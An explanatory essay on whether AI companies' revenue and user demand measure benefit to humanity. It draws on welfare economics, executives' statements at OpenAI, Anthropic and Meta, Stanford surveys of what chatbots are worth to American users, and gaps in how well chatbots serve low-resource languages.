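# Whether market demand can stand in for humanity-wide benefit in AI design

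## The argument that serving customers serves humanity

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe their purpose as benefiting humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included the words "for the benefit of humanity" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing and warned that it could not assure investors of success. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, promises to bring "superintelligence", AI beyond human ability, to everyone.

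All three are also businesses, and they have to decide what their models should be good at, which requests to answer and whom to serve. A company that took its purpose literally might act as a trustee, working out what is best for the eight billion people now alive, and perhaps for those not yet born, and building that. In practice AI companies mostly build what people will buy or use, and executives often defend this as the way to carry out the mission. Adam Smith made an early version of this argument in 1776, when he wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. Twentieth-century economists worked out the conditions under which something like his claim is true.

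People who make this argument tend to conflate three claims. The first is that what customers pay for a product shows how much good it does. The second is that revenue pays for other work that benefits humanity, whatever the product does for its buyers. The third is that customers are the best available judges of what is good for them, because although they may be wrong, a company that decided for them would be wrong more often. Each claim needs its own support, and an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

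### Sales as evidence

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), treats revenue as evidence of how well the company serves its customers. She writes that its business model should scale with the value its models deliver, and that customers' spending on its programming interface grows in direct proportion to the outcomes they get. She also refers to "our ability to serve customers—as measured by revenue". By that measure, OpenAI's service to customers grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025, as annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Over the same period, the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts.

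Friar claims only that revenue measures service to customers. The step from customers to humanity comes from OpenAI's mission, and her readers have to make it themselves. Revenue is also hard to interpret. By her figures for revenue and computing capacity, OpenAI took in roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. Its models improved a great deal in that period, so if revenue tracked benefit, one might expect revenue per gigawatt to have risen. Friar believes that more computing would have brought faster adoption and more revenue, which suggests that OpenAI was selling about as much as it could supply. Falling prices may have passed the improvement on to users, in which case revenue understated it.

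Economists have terms for what revenue leaves out. A person's *willingness to pay* for a good is the most she would give for it, which depends on how much she wants it and how much money she has. Her *willingness to accept* is the least she would take to give up a good she already has. *Consumer surplus* is the monetary value users place on a good minus what they pay for it.

Suppose that an AI translation service has three possible users. A consultant who earns $10,000 a month would pay up to $200 a month for it, to polish her presentations. A student would pay $30. A farm worker who earns $150 a month would pay $8. He wants to read the instructions on pesticides and medicines, and $8 is what he can spare. Leaving the seller's costs aside, three possible prices give these results:

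| Monthly price | Who buys | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | All three | $0 | $238 |
| $20 | Consultant and student | $40 | $190 |
| $150 | Consultant | $150 | $50 |

Revenue rises down the table while the users' gain falls. Raising the price from $20 to $150 nearly quadruples the company's revenue, but the student loses the service altogether. So revenue can be misleading even about the benefit to customers. Consumer surplus is a better market gauge of that benefit, and economists try to estimate it by surveying people about the value of chatbots.

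Consumer surplus does not solve the farm worker's problem, though. At a price of zero, the consultant's surplus is twenty-five times his, even though his $8 is more than 5 per cent of his income and her $200 is 2 per cent of hers. The value an economist records for him also depends on whether he already has the service. If he did, he might refuse to sell it for less than $60, because his income limits what he can pay but not what he can ask.

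### What the first welfare theorem proves

The best-known formal case for trusting markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in 1951. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, given these assumptions:

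- Buyers and sellers take prices as given, because none of them is large enough to move a price.
- A market exists for everything that anyone cares about, so that nobody's consumption or production affects other people except through prices.
- Buyers know what they are buying.
- Each person would always prefer to have a little more of something.

The proof begins by supposing that some rearrangement of an equilibrium makes one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must receive a bundle of goods that she could not afford at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else must receive a bundle that costs at least as much as the one they chose. If *p* is the vector of prices, *xᵢ* is what person *i* chose and *yᵢ* is what she would get after the rearrangement, then *p·yᵢ* ≥ *p·xᵢ* for everyone, with a strict inequality for the person who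 gains. Adding these up gives *p*·Σ*yᵢ* > *p*·Σ*xᵢ*. But profit-maximising firms have already made the total value of output as large as it can be at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the rearranged bundles, and no such rearrangement exists.

That proof doesn't depend on how much each person owned at the start. Suppose two people share 100 hours of computing time and both always want more. A split of 99 to 1 is Pareto efficient, and so is a split of 50 to 50, because in either case nobody can give one person more without taking from the other. Among eight billion people, an efficient outcome can leave most of them with next to nothing.

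Economists usually reply with the second welfare theorem. Under some further assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then letting markets work. This is a good argument for taxes and transfers, but it does not make sales under the existing distribution of wealth a measure of human benefit. The AI market also does not closely match the theorem's assumptions. A handful of companies sell the leading models and set their own prices. They also spend heavily on training before the first sale, so they would not recover that spending if they charged only what it costs to produce one more answer.

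Another gap between the theorem and the claim about humanity is that the proof counts a person as "better off" when she gets something she prefers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) and in earlier work with Michael McPherson, denies that getting what one prefers is the same as faring well, because people can prefer things by mistake or for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. Hausman nevertheless thinks that choices can be good evidence of welfare when the chooser is pursuing her own interest, is well informed, and is a good judge of what benefits her.

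A programmer who pays for a coding assistant with her own money comes close to meeting all three conditions. She is buying for herself, she finds out within minutes whether the code runs, and she has written enough code to know what helps. When an employer buys a system to screen job applicants, we may learn a good deal about the employer's interests but nothing about the applicants'. The same caution applies to much of the money that AI companies earn from other businesses. A firm's willingness to pay reflects the profit it expects, and some of that profit may come from wages it no longer has to pay.

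### Sales as a means

None of this counts against defending sales as a means to an end. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company writes that Claude is central to its commercial success, which in turn "is central to our mission", because it allows the company to do research on frontier models (the most advanced of their time) and increases its wider impact. This reasoning rests on Anthropic's bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. The legal-affairs site Lawfare reports that the company insists its stated values are not a cover for purely commercial motives.

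On this account, serving customers helps humanity by funding other work, so the product itself need not do humanity any good. A lottery that pays for hospitals is defended in the same way, by pointing to the hospitals rather than to the pleasure of the people who buy tickets. Evidence about how much customers gain from Claude, or how much they love it, would therefore neither prove nor refute the argument. Anthropic needs to show that the money goes to work that helps humanity, that this work would not happen otherwise, and that the company does not do more harm in earning the money than good in spending it.

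The last of these is the most difficult because the models Anthropic studies are also the models it sells, and competition for customers may speed up the technology whose dangers its researchers hope to reduce. Much depends on whether powerful AI is coming "regardless". If it would arrive at about the same time with or without Anthropic, the company's sales add resources for safety while adding little danger. But if each strong competitor makes the others hurry, the company is helping to bring about the situation it gives as its reason for taking part.

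Friar also argues that revenue is a means, but in her account it goes back into the business. Revenue pays for computing, which leads to better models, better products, and then more revenue. Even scientific research and drug discovery appear in her post as fields where new kinds of pricing will emerge. The benefit of this cycle to humanity therefore depends on what the products do for people, so the argument again relies on sales as evidence of that benefit. Anthropic names purposes outside the cycle, and an outsider could at least try to check whether the money reaches them.

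A good use for the money would still not justify every way of earning it. The philosopher Joseph Heath tries to identify the limits in his essay collection *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He starts by asking why we let firms charge us as much as they can when we would think badly of a friend who did the same. His answer is that society tolerates the profit motive because competition between profit-seekers, in conditions like those of the first welfare theorem, leads to efficient outcomes that no participant has to aim at. He therefore argues that a firm may seek profit so long as it does not exploit market failures, situations in which the theorem's conditions do not hold.

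The duty applies even where the law has gaps. A manager who follows Heath does not shift costs onto outsiders, exploit customers' ignorance, or keep rivals out by anything other than price and quality. She does not lobby against a regulation that would correct a market failure, even if the regulation would cost her firm money. Heath compares business to competitive sport, in which players may try as hard as they like to beat each other, but not in ways that undermine the purpose of the game.

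Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best complicates this view. They showed that when one condition for efficiency fails, meeting more of the others can make the outcome worse. In a market with several failures, a firm therefore cannot be sure that refusing to exploit one of them improves the result. Heath's rule is probably best read as a sensible guide to conduct rather than as a consequence of the theorem.

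Heath leaves the distribution of income to the state, so in his view a firm that sells only to people who can afford its product does nothing wrong. A maker of luxury watches can meet all of Heath's requirements, but it would be odd for it to claim that it works for all of humanity. An AI company that makes this claim has taken on more than Heath requires, and it cannot defend the claim by pointing out that it breaks none of his rules.

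### Customers have no better judge

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues against designers deciding for users what is good for them. In the 2025 podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to make sure that people's relationships with AI friends and therapists would be healthy. Zuckerberg answered that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives, and that designers who are too prescriptive at the start often cut off value. When a designer thinks something is bad and the user thinks it is really valuable, he said, most of the time "they're right and you're wrong", and the designer just hasn't found the framework that would explain its value.

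Zuckerberg made the same argument to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*. Thompson recalled that in 2017 Zuckerberg had wanted less video in Meta's apps so that people would feel good about using them. Zuckerberg replied that he had made many mistakes in that period by deferring to "so-called experts" about what was valuable for people. He said that some research helps, but that when an expert calls something bad and users call it good, the users are probably right "9 times out of 10". He gave no data for the ratio, which seems to summarize his experience.

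This attitude has a serious theory behind it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that nobody could collect the knowledge a planner would need. Much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. In his main example, tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises, so people who use tin use less of it, and producers of substitutes expand. Hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarcer. The price lets each of them act on knowledge that other people hold.

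An AI company deciding what its models should be good at is somewhat like a central planner, because no research team can list in advance what a beekeeper, a probate clerk and a patient with a rare disease would each want from a chatbot. The company finds out by selling to them or just giving them free access. I think this is the best reason for an AI company to pay attention to demand, and it holds even if sales are a bad measure of benefit.

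Two limits on Hayek's argument matter for AI, however. First, prices convey knowledge only from people who have money and somewhere to spend it, and they reflect a cost only if somebody charges for it. Second, a free or flat-rate service hardly has a price in Hayek's sense, because users pay nothing extra for each additional question. The company instead gets a record of their behaviour, which its staff must interpret with much of the discretion of a central planner.

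Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta develops its assistant based on the value people report, what they say they want, and their revealed preferences, meaning what their choices show they prefer, rather than what they say or would endorse on reflection. These measures can disagree, and then someone at Meta has to choose between them. Patel raised such a case. He called himself pretty libertarian about such things, but he doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend on it. He also worried about a demonstration of Meta's glasses in which short videos scrolled past at the edge of his vision. Zuckerberg answered that it was only a demonstration, that people have a good sense of what they want, and that they would not much like such a product.

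That answer does not address the TikTok example, where the user's behaviour conflicts with her own judgment, not an expert's. The rule that users are usually right does not help a designer decide whether to trust her judgment or her behaviour.

Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants more, perhaps fifteen. He expects AI to meet some of that demand, though he granted that physical company is better when people can have it. If a lonely man subscribes to an AI companion, his choice shows that he prefers it to the other options he had that evening. It doesn't indicate whether he would have preferred help meeting people, if anyone had offered it.

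Zuckerberg does not defer to all his customers. He told Stratechery that Meta is better than advertisers at finding the people who will respond to their products, and that it effectively discourages them from limiting their audience. One can reconcile this with deferring to customers elsewhere by saying that customers know their own goals best, while a company may know more about how to reach them. But many questions about AI products are about how to reach a goal. A student knows that she wants to learn chemistry, but a researcher with test results may know better than she does whether a given AI tutor will teach it to her.

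In his essays, Zuckerberg shifts the question from who knows best to who should decide. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, he promises to let people direct the technology "towards what they value in their own lives", and contrasts this with a future in which a central authority automates all valuable work and humanity lives on a dole. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he goes further, arguing that because there is no single objective answer to how people define the best life, the best approach is to let them decide what matters in their own lives.

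This position is stronger than the claim about experts, because people may have a right to run their own lives even when they run them badly. It is strongest when a choice mainly affects the person making it. It gives no guidance about people who are not customers, since a company cannot defer to choices they have never had the chance to make.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish pleasing a user from benefiting society. They start from the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals we want, and ask whose goals those are. A system is *directly aligned* when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. It is *socially aligned* when its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

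In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation increases. If this dismays him, he has a problem of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the same software does the same damage, but it is doing what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment.

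The two kinds of alignment differ because of *externalities*, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the buyer and seller and that the price leaves out. Among the costs, Korinek and Balwit mention surveillance, unfair discrimination against people who apply for jobs or loans, and harm to democratic processes. They also mention benefits. A tool for scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than its developer earns from it, so judging a system by its sales can underestimate the good it does. They don't ask developers to eliminate every external cost. A system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having if society would choose that tradeoff.

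They also count the fall in wages when AI displaces workers, which economists call a pecuniary externality because it works through prices. It is compatible with the first welfare theorem, since a market can stay efficient while its workers grow poorer. It matters only to someone who cares how gains and losses are distributed, and judging that requires a social welfare function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility, while a Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores an outcome by how well the worst-off person does. Korinek and Balwit point out that if utility rises linearly with consumption, maximising the utilitarian sum means maximising total consumption and ignoring distribution. Anyone who treats total consumer surplus as the measure of social benefit makes much the same assumption. Under a Rawlsian function,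 the best price for the translation service is one that the farm worker can afford.

Meta defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. This is direct alignment, and Zuckerberg argues against going further because people's values conflict, so no system could align with all of them at once. Korinek and Balwit accept much of this argument. They cite Arrow's result that no general method other than dictatorship will turn everyone's preferences into a complete and rational ranking for society. They also warn that an altruist who runs an AI system on society's behalf becomes a dictator whenever his idea of what society prefers differs from what it actually prefers.

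The members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C while they disagree about B and C, so disagreement does not mean that only individual goals remain. A developer can respect the part of the ranking that nearly everyone shares, such as the views that saving lives is good and that discriminating against minorities is wrong, and leave the rest to individual freedom or to politics. A company therefore has more options than Zuckerberg suggests, because it can refuse to impose its own idea of the good life and still take account of people who are not its users.

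Zuckerberg proposes a balance of power as the remedy for conflicts between people. He writes that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court if nobody else had one, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone did. This is plausible to the extent that the lawyers are equally good. But the same essay describes an auction for people who want more computing than the free version provides, and Zuckerberg expects it to direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". An auction directs capacity to those who will pay most for it, and willingness to pay rises with wealth. Although the free version narrows the gap, a landlord could still outbid his tenant and come to court with the better lawyer.

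### The conditions that sales as evidence would need

For sales to measure benefit to humanity, buyers would first need roughly equal purchasing power, so that a dollar meant about the same to each of them. Zuckerberg told Patel that people who want software-engineering agents would probably pay thousands or even hundreds of thousands of dollars for them. A sale at that price may reflect a great benefit, but it also reflects the buyer's wealth, and nobody can separate the two from the sale alone.

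For the argument to hold, a sale must affect nobody outside it, or the price must include those effects. A company that sells an AI system for writing complaints to local councils may have delighted customers, while council staff have to read the complaints and residents wait longer for an answer.

Market demand could stand in for humanity-wide benefit only if everyone affected were able to bid. Some people lack the money, while small children, people without an internet connection and people not yet born place no bids at any price. Users of an advertising-funded service do not bid in its main market either, because the paying customers are advertisers. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a quarter. That figure measures what advertisers pay to reach people, which may have little to do with what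 the service is worth to those people.

For market demand to show that a product benefits people, they would have to endorse the choices they make. If a man deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it every Monday, a company that counts only installs will conclude that he values it, even though the deletions suggest that he would rather not use it.

Finally, buyers would have to be able to judge the quality of what they buy. Economists use the term *credence good* for something whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, such as medical advice or car repairs. Friar lists making sense of health symptoms among the everyday uses of ChatGPT. A user who gets a clear and reassuring answer may renew her subscription even if the answer was wrong, since her symptoms may well pass anyway.

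## What American users say chatbots are worth to them

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so company accounts don't show what they gain. A group of economists, several of them at Stanford University, has tried to measure the gain directly in a project called GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what people buy, so it mostly leaves out free services. GDP-B instead measures how much money it would take to get people to go without a product. The results are the best evidence so far for the argument that AI companies do good by serving their users.

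In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults who use AI tools, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They made each person one offer of money to give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, which the person could only accept or decline. They drew each offer at random from seven amounts: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

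Few people have thought about how much money they would want to give up ChatGPT for a month, and accepting or refusing an offer is easier than naming a figure. Because the offers are assigned at random, people offered $50 are on average like people offered $100, so a difference in how many accept should come from the amount offered.

The question measures willingness to accept, which suits a good that people already have, and it gives a value net of the price. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the results, that someone who gives up a product no longer has to buy it and will allow for that saving in her answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a chatbot worth $120 a month to her should therefore accept anything above $100 to give it up for a month, and that $100 is her consumer surplus.

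### From yes and no to $172 billion

The economists fit a curve to the answers using a logit, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no choices. One can write their curve like this, where *p* is the monthly offer:

share of users who keep access = 1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^*b*)

*m* is the median valuation, since the share is one half at *p* = *m*, and *b* sets how quickly acceptance grows as the offer rises.

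The mean valuation is the area under this curve. A user who would refuse every offer below $60 and accept every offer above it counts as one person at each price up to $60, so she adds 60 to the area. The economists stop counting at $500, their highest offer, so they count someone who would refuse $5,000 as valuing her chatbots at $500. They then multiply the mean by the number of American users and by twelve months.

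| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

Elsewhere, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the 2025 median as $2.27 and don't explain the difference. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the median tripled, which is consistent with $3.39, but puts the earlier total at $112 billion.

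The number of users comes from a separate national survey, which found that 48 per cent of adults used generative AI in early 2025 and 56 per cent late that year. The economists apply these rates only to people under 65, so the total leaves out older users and is too low to that extent.

By Nguyen's method, higher valuations account for about $31 billion of the increase between the two surveys and additional users for about $19 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from the new users also having the higher valuations. A third survey, in July 2026, found a total of $183 billion, 58 per cent more than a year earlier. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average valuation had fallen slightly.

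### Why revenue misses most of it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate of American users' gains with $14.2 billion, which they describe as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. By these figures, American users alone gained about twelve times what the companies earned from consumers worldwide.

The smaller number does not quite fit that description. It was a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025) of worldwide spending on generative AI models that year. Gartner's announcement discusses spending by organisations and has no separate figure for consumers. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 spending at about $13 billion and forecast about $28 billion for 2026. The latest surplus is between six and seven times the 2026 forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 was more than $20 billion, which is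 above Gartner's 2025 figure for the whole market, so either Gartner defines the market narrowly or OpenAI's annualised figure was well above its actual revenue that year.

*AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a Hindustan Times reprint of an article by members of the same group, estimates that American users gained a surplus of $97 billion in 2024, against roughly $7 billion of American revenue for the same four companies. None of these comparisons is exact, but in all of them users gain several times what the companies earn.

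The most obvious reason is that three-quarters of the people in the March survey had no paid subscription. A subscription also costs the same whether the buyer would miss it a little or a great deal. Competition matters too, because the survey question is about losing every AI tool at once, whereas a customer deciding whether to pay OpenAI can go to Google instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value them significantly more, once other factors were held constant. They suggest that the average user may find the tools close substitutes.

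If so, no single company can claim the $172 billion, or even a portion matching its market share, as its own contribution. If one chatbot disappeared, most of its users would switch to another and lose little. The surplus is evidence that people benefit from chatbots, but it doesn't measure how much they benefit from the existence of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The gap between surplus and revenue predates chatbots. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 3 per cent of the social returns to major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. A company that wants credit for serving humanity can reasonably say that its revenue understates its value to users.

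Revenue seems a less reliable guide to how fast the benefit is growing. Gartner's figures imply that spending on generative models will rise by 117 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the Stanford estimate of surplus rose by 58 per cent in the year to July 2026. The two series cover different customers and countries, so the exact difference shouldn't be given much weight. But revenue can grow because a company starts charging for what it used to give away, which brings its users no benefit.

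### How few users hold most of the value

The mean valuation in March 2026 was nearly eleven times the median. Half of the users would have given up all chatbots for a month in exchange for less than the price of a cheap lunch. Nguyen interprets the gap as a sign that a small number of users get outsized value from the tools, and one can estimate how small from the fitted curve.

The paper does not give the curve's coefficients, but its published results are enough to recover them approximately. With *m* at $11.48, a *b* of about 0.41 gives an area of $124.50 up to the $500 cap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the offer raises the probability of acceptance by 0.084 to 0.087 on average. A *b* of 0.41 implies an increase of 0.085, which is within that range. Doubling the offer therefore persuades only about six more people in a hundred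 to accept.

The following table is arithmetic from that curve and not a result that the economists report. Its figures are rounded.

| What a month's access is worth to the user | Share of users | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $11.48 | 50% | 1% |
| $11.48 to $100 | 21% | 7% |
| $100 to $500 | 12% | 22% |
| More than $500 (counted as $500) | 18% | 70% |

On this estimate, the 29 per cent of users who value their access at more than $100 a month account for about nine-tenths of the total value, and the half who value it least account for about one-hundredth. If every user had the median valuation, the annual total would fall from $172 billion to $16 billion, which is close to Gartner's forecast of worldwide spending on the models in 2025.

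The curve probably overstates the top group. It predicts that nearly 18 per cent of users would refuse $500, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12 per cent did. Roughly 270 people saw each offer, so the gap is about fifteen people, somewhat more than chance would usually produce. Lowering the curve to match the 12 per cent would reduce the mean by perhaps $7, and users with valuations above $100 would still account for about nine-tenths of the value.

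The cap makes a much bigger difference. When *b* is less than 1, the area under this kind of curve grows without limit as the price rises, so the mean is finite only because the economists stopped at some price. With the same curve, a $200 cap would have given a total of about $89 billion, and a $1,000 cap about $279 billion. The $172 billion total is therefore partly a result of choosing $500 as the highest offer, though the economists call that cap conservative and it does exclude real value at the top. The growth from one survey to the next is more trustworthy than the totals themselves, because the cap stayed the same.

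The total averages about $1,500 a year for each of 115 million people, but the typical user would apparently accept less than a tenth of that to give up chatbots. The value is concentrated among fewer people than the total suggests, which isn't a defect in itself. A blind man who uses a chatbot to read his post might well refuse $500, and he would be right to.

The people who value chatbots most are mostly frequent users. With other characteristics held constant, the median valuation is $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users. It is also $9.10 higher for people who use AI at work, and $9.40 higher for men than for women. For paid subscribers, it is only $2.90 higher than for people who pay nothing. These valuations are net of what people already pay, so the two groups must differ by more than that in how much they value the product itself. But because subscribers'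 net gain is barely higher, a company that looked only at them would miss many of the people it helps most.

### Income matters less than one might expect

In the translation example, the consultant's valuation counted for far more than the farm worker's partly because the consultant was richer. One might object that wealth also drives the Stanford results, and that value is concentrated among some users largely because they have more money.

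The March survey gives this objection little support. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control only for demographics, a one-unit rise in their income measure is associated with a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of accepting an offer. When they also control for how people use AI, the effect shrinks to 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. College education has no significant effect in any version.

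The second result may understate the effect of income. If better-paid people tend to have jobs in which chatbots help, and therefore use them more, then holding use constant removes part of that effect. The first result allows for this, but even there the effect of income is modest compared with that of frequency of use, which is 15.6 to 19 points per unit.

The weak effect of income on valuations counts in favour of willingness to accept as a measure. Economists can correct for inequality with distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. If valuations were unrelated to income, weights that averaged one across users would leave the American total unchanged. But the researchers sampled only people in a rich country who had used AI, so their finding is not evidence about people too poor to get access.

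### Whether the answers can be trusted

The choices in the Stanford surveys were imaginary, so nobody received the money or lost a chatbot. Answers can therefore differ from what people would really do, an error economists call hypothetical bias. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A respondent might refuse $200 to show how much she likes ChatGPT, or accept $10 without thinking about the report she has to write next week. They argue that the bias is probably present in every wave, which would again make the trend across waves more reliable than the dollar estimate from any one of them.

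Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check with real money in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who said they would stop using AI assistants for $40 a week. They asked a randomly chosen half to stop for two weeks and the others for a single day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the study, 214 complied fully, so people who accept an offer of this size mostly seem to mean it. The experiment didn't test whether the people who refuse $500 mean it too, and they matter most for the total.

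Survey answers can also be too low. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about five uses of AI, from administrative help to romance. Making the service free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance. They attribute the smaller increase to stigma, which leads people to report less interest than they have. After correcting for stigma, they estimate that a free romantic companion would have a positive surplus. The Stanford surveys were anonymous, which may reduce the problem.

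Brynjolfsson and colleagues give other reasons why their total may be too low. Many people now encounter AI in search results and customer service, and may not think of these when they answer. Someone who would accept $50 to give up chatbots for a month might want far more than $600 to give them up for a year, because a month's tasks are easier to postpone than a year's.

The sample may instead inflate the estimate. The economists recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys. They set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but people who do online tasks for money may well find more uses for a chatbot than others in the same demographic group. Using an outside survey to count chatbot users improves the estimate of how many there are, but doesn't correct for how much each of them values the tools. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*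 reports that the lead author co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so he also has an interest to declare. The group has published its questionnaire, so other researchers can repeat the survey.

Even if every answer were honest, the survey would not be a full measure of welfare. The authors say it excludes companies' profits and effects such as digital addiction, lost or gained expertise, and changes in the rate of scientific discovery. A person who cannot stop using a product may demand a high price for giving it up, and the survey records that price as a benefit.

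Some of the value may also depend on what other people do. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, found that social forces increased parents' willingness to pay for their teenagers' AI tools by more than 60 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues looked for effects that users might not consider when they name a price. Compared with the control group, people who stopped using chatbots for two weeks became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the ban ended. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked a chatbot for. More than four-fifths of the whole sample used ChatGPT most often for productivity. About four-fifths had also used AI for social purposes at some point, but only 3.2 per cent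 of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

A woman who asks ChatGPT for a recipe probably does not consider that she would otherwise have phoned her sister. If she values the call more than she realises, she overstates what the chatbot is worth to her. Her sister also loses the call, and a survey of what chatbots are worth to their users would not measure that loss.

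The effect was small, though, and stopping had no significant effect on people's emotional state, their wider psychological well-being or the hours they worked. Fourteen per cent of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26 per cent of the other group, though the researchers' checks for this difference gave similar estimates. The larger problem with comparing this result to the $172 billion is that everyone in the experiment had agreed to stop for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. On the fitted curve, about a quarter of users would refuse that amount, and they account for nearly nine-tenths of the measured value. The experiment could not test whether those people would also be less lonely without their chatbots.

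## Which languages and countries chatbots are built for

The Stanford economists found only a weak link between income and how much people value chatbots, but they surveyed one rich country. Average incomes can differ between countries by a factor of twenty or more, and what people can spend on software varies with income. A company that decides what to build based on its revenue will therefore focus mostly on a small part of humanity.

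A small number of customers provide much of Anthropic's revenue. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company's five biggest customers provided about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10 per cent. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), about 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each over the year to September. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the United States' share of 2025 sales at nearly two-thirds. Customers who pay by usage provided about $3.8 billion of that year's $4.6 billion in revenue, and subscriptions provided $789 million.

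Five customers can represent many people. A bank that runs its help line on Claude is buying partly on behalf of its account holders, but the bank decides what the help line is for.

OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic and earns far less from each. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom just over 100 million, or about one in twelve, pay. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, or roughly $8 per weekly user. Anthropic took in $17 billion in its latest quarter from about 40 million customers, or roughly $425 each. The comparison is rough because the two companies count customers differently.

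Suppose a team at one of these companies has enough engineers for one project this quarter. It can reduce the errors in the code its model writes, or it can make the model's answers in Hausa as good as its answers in English. The largest customers will notice better code within days, and they could switch to a rival whose model writes better code. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, mostly in Nigeria and Niger, but they will bring in little revenue whichever project the team picks. If the team ranks projects by revenue, it will treat Hausa speakers as though they matter less, even if nobody on the team believes that.

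### Why a model is worse in some languages

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters 2026) notes that English and a few other languages dominate Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A language with little such text is called *low-resource*. Training gives the model fewer examples of its grammar and idiom, and fewer facts written in it. Some knowledge carries over from other languages, so a model trained on English text about cholera may be able to explain the treatment in Yoruba, but this does not help with knowledge that exists only in Yoruba.

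The second handicap comes from the *tokenizer*, which cuts text into tokens, the units the model takes in and produces. Developers usually build its vocabulary by starting from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, "hospital" soon becomes a single token, while the Amharic word for hospital may remain split into several. AI companies charge software developers by the token, so a sentence that takes three times as many tokens costs three times as much. It also takes longer to produce and uses up more of the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once.

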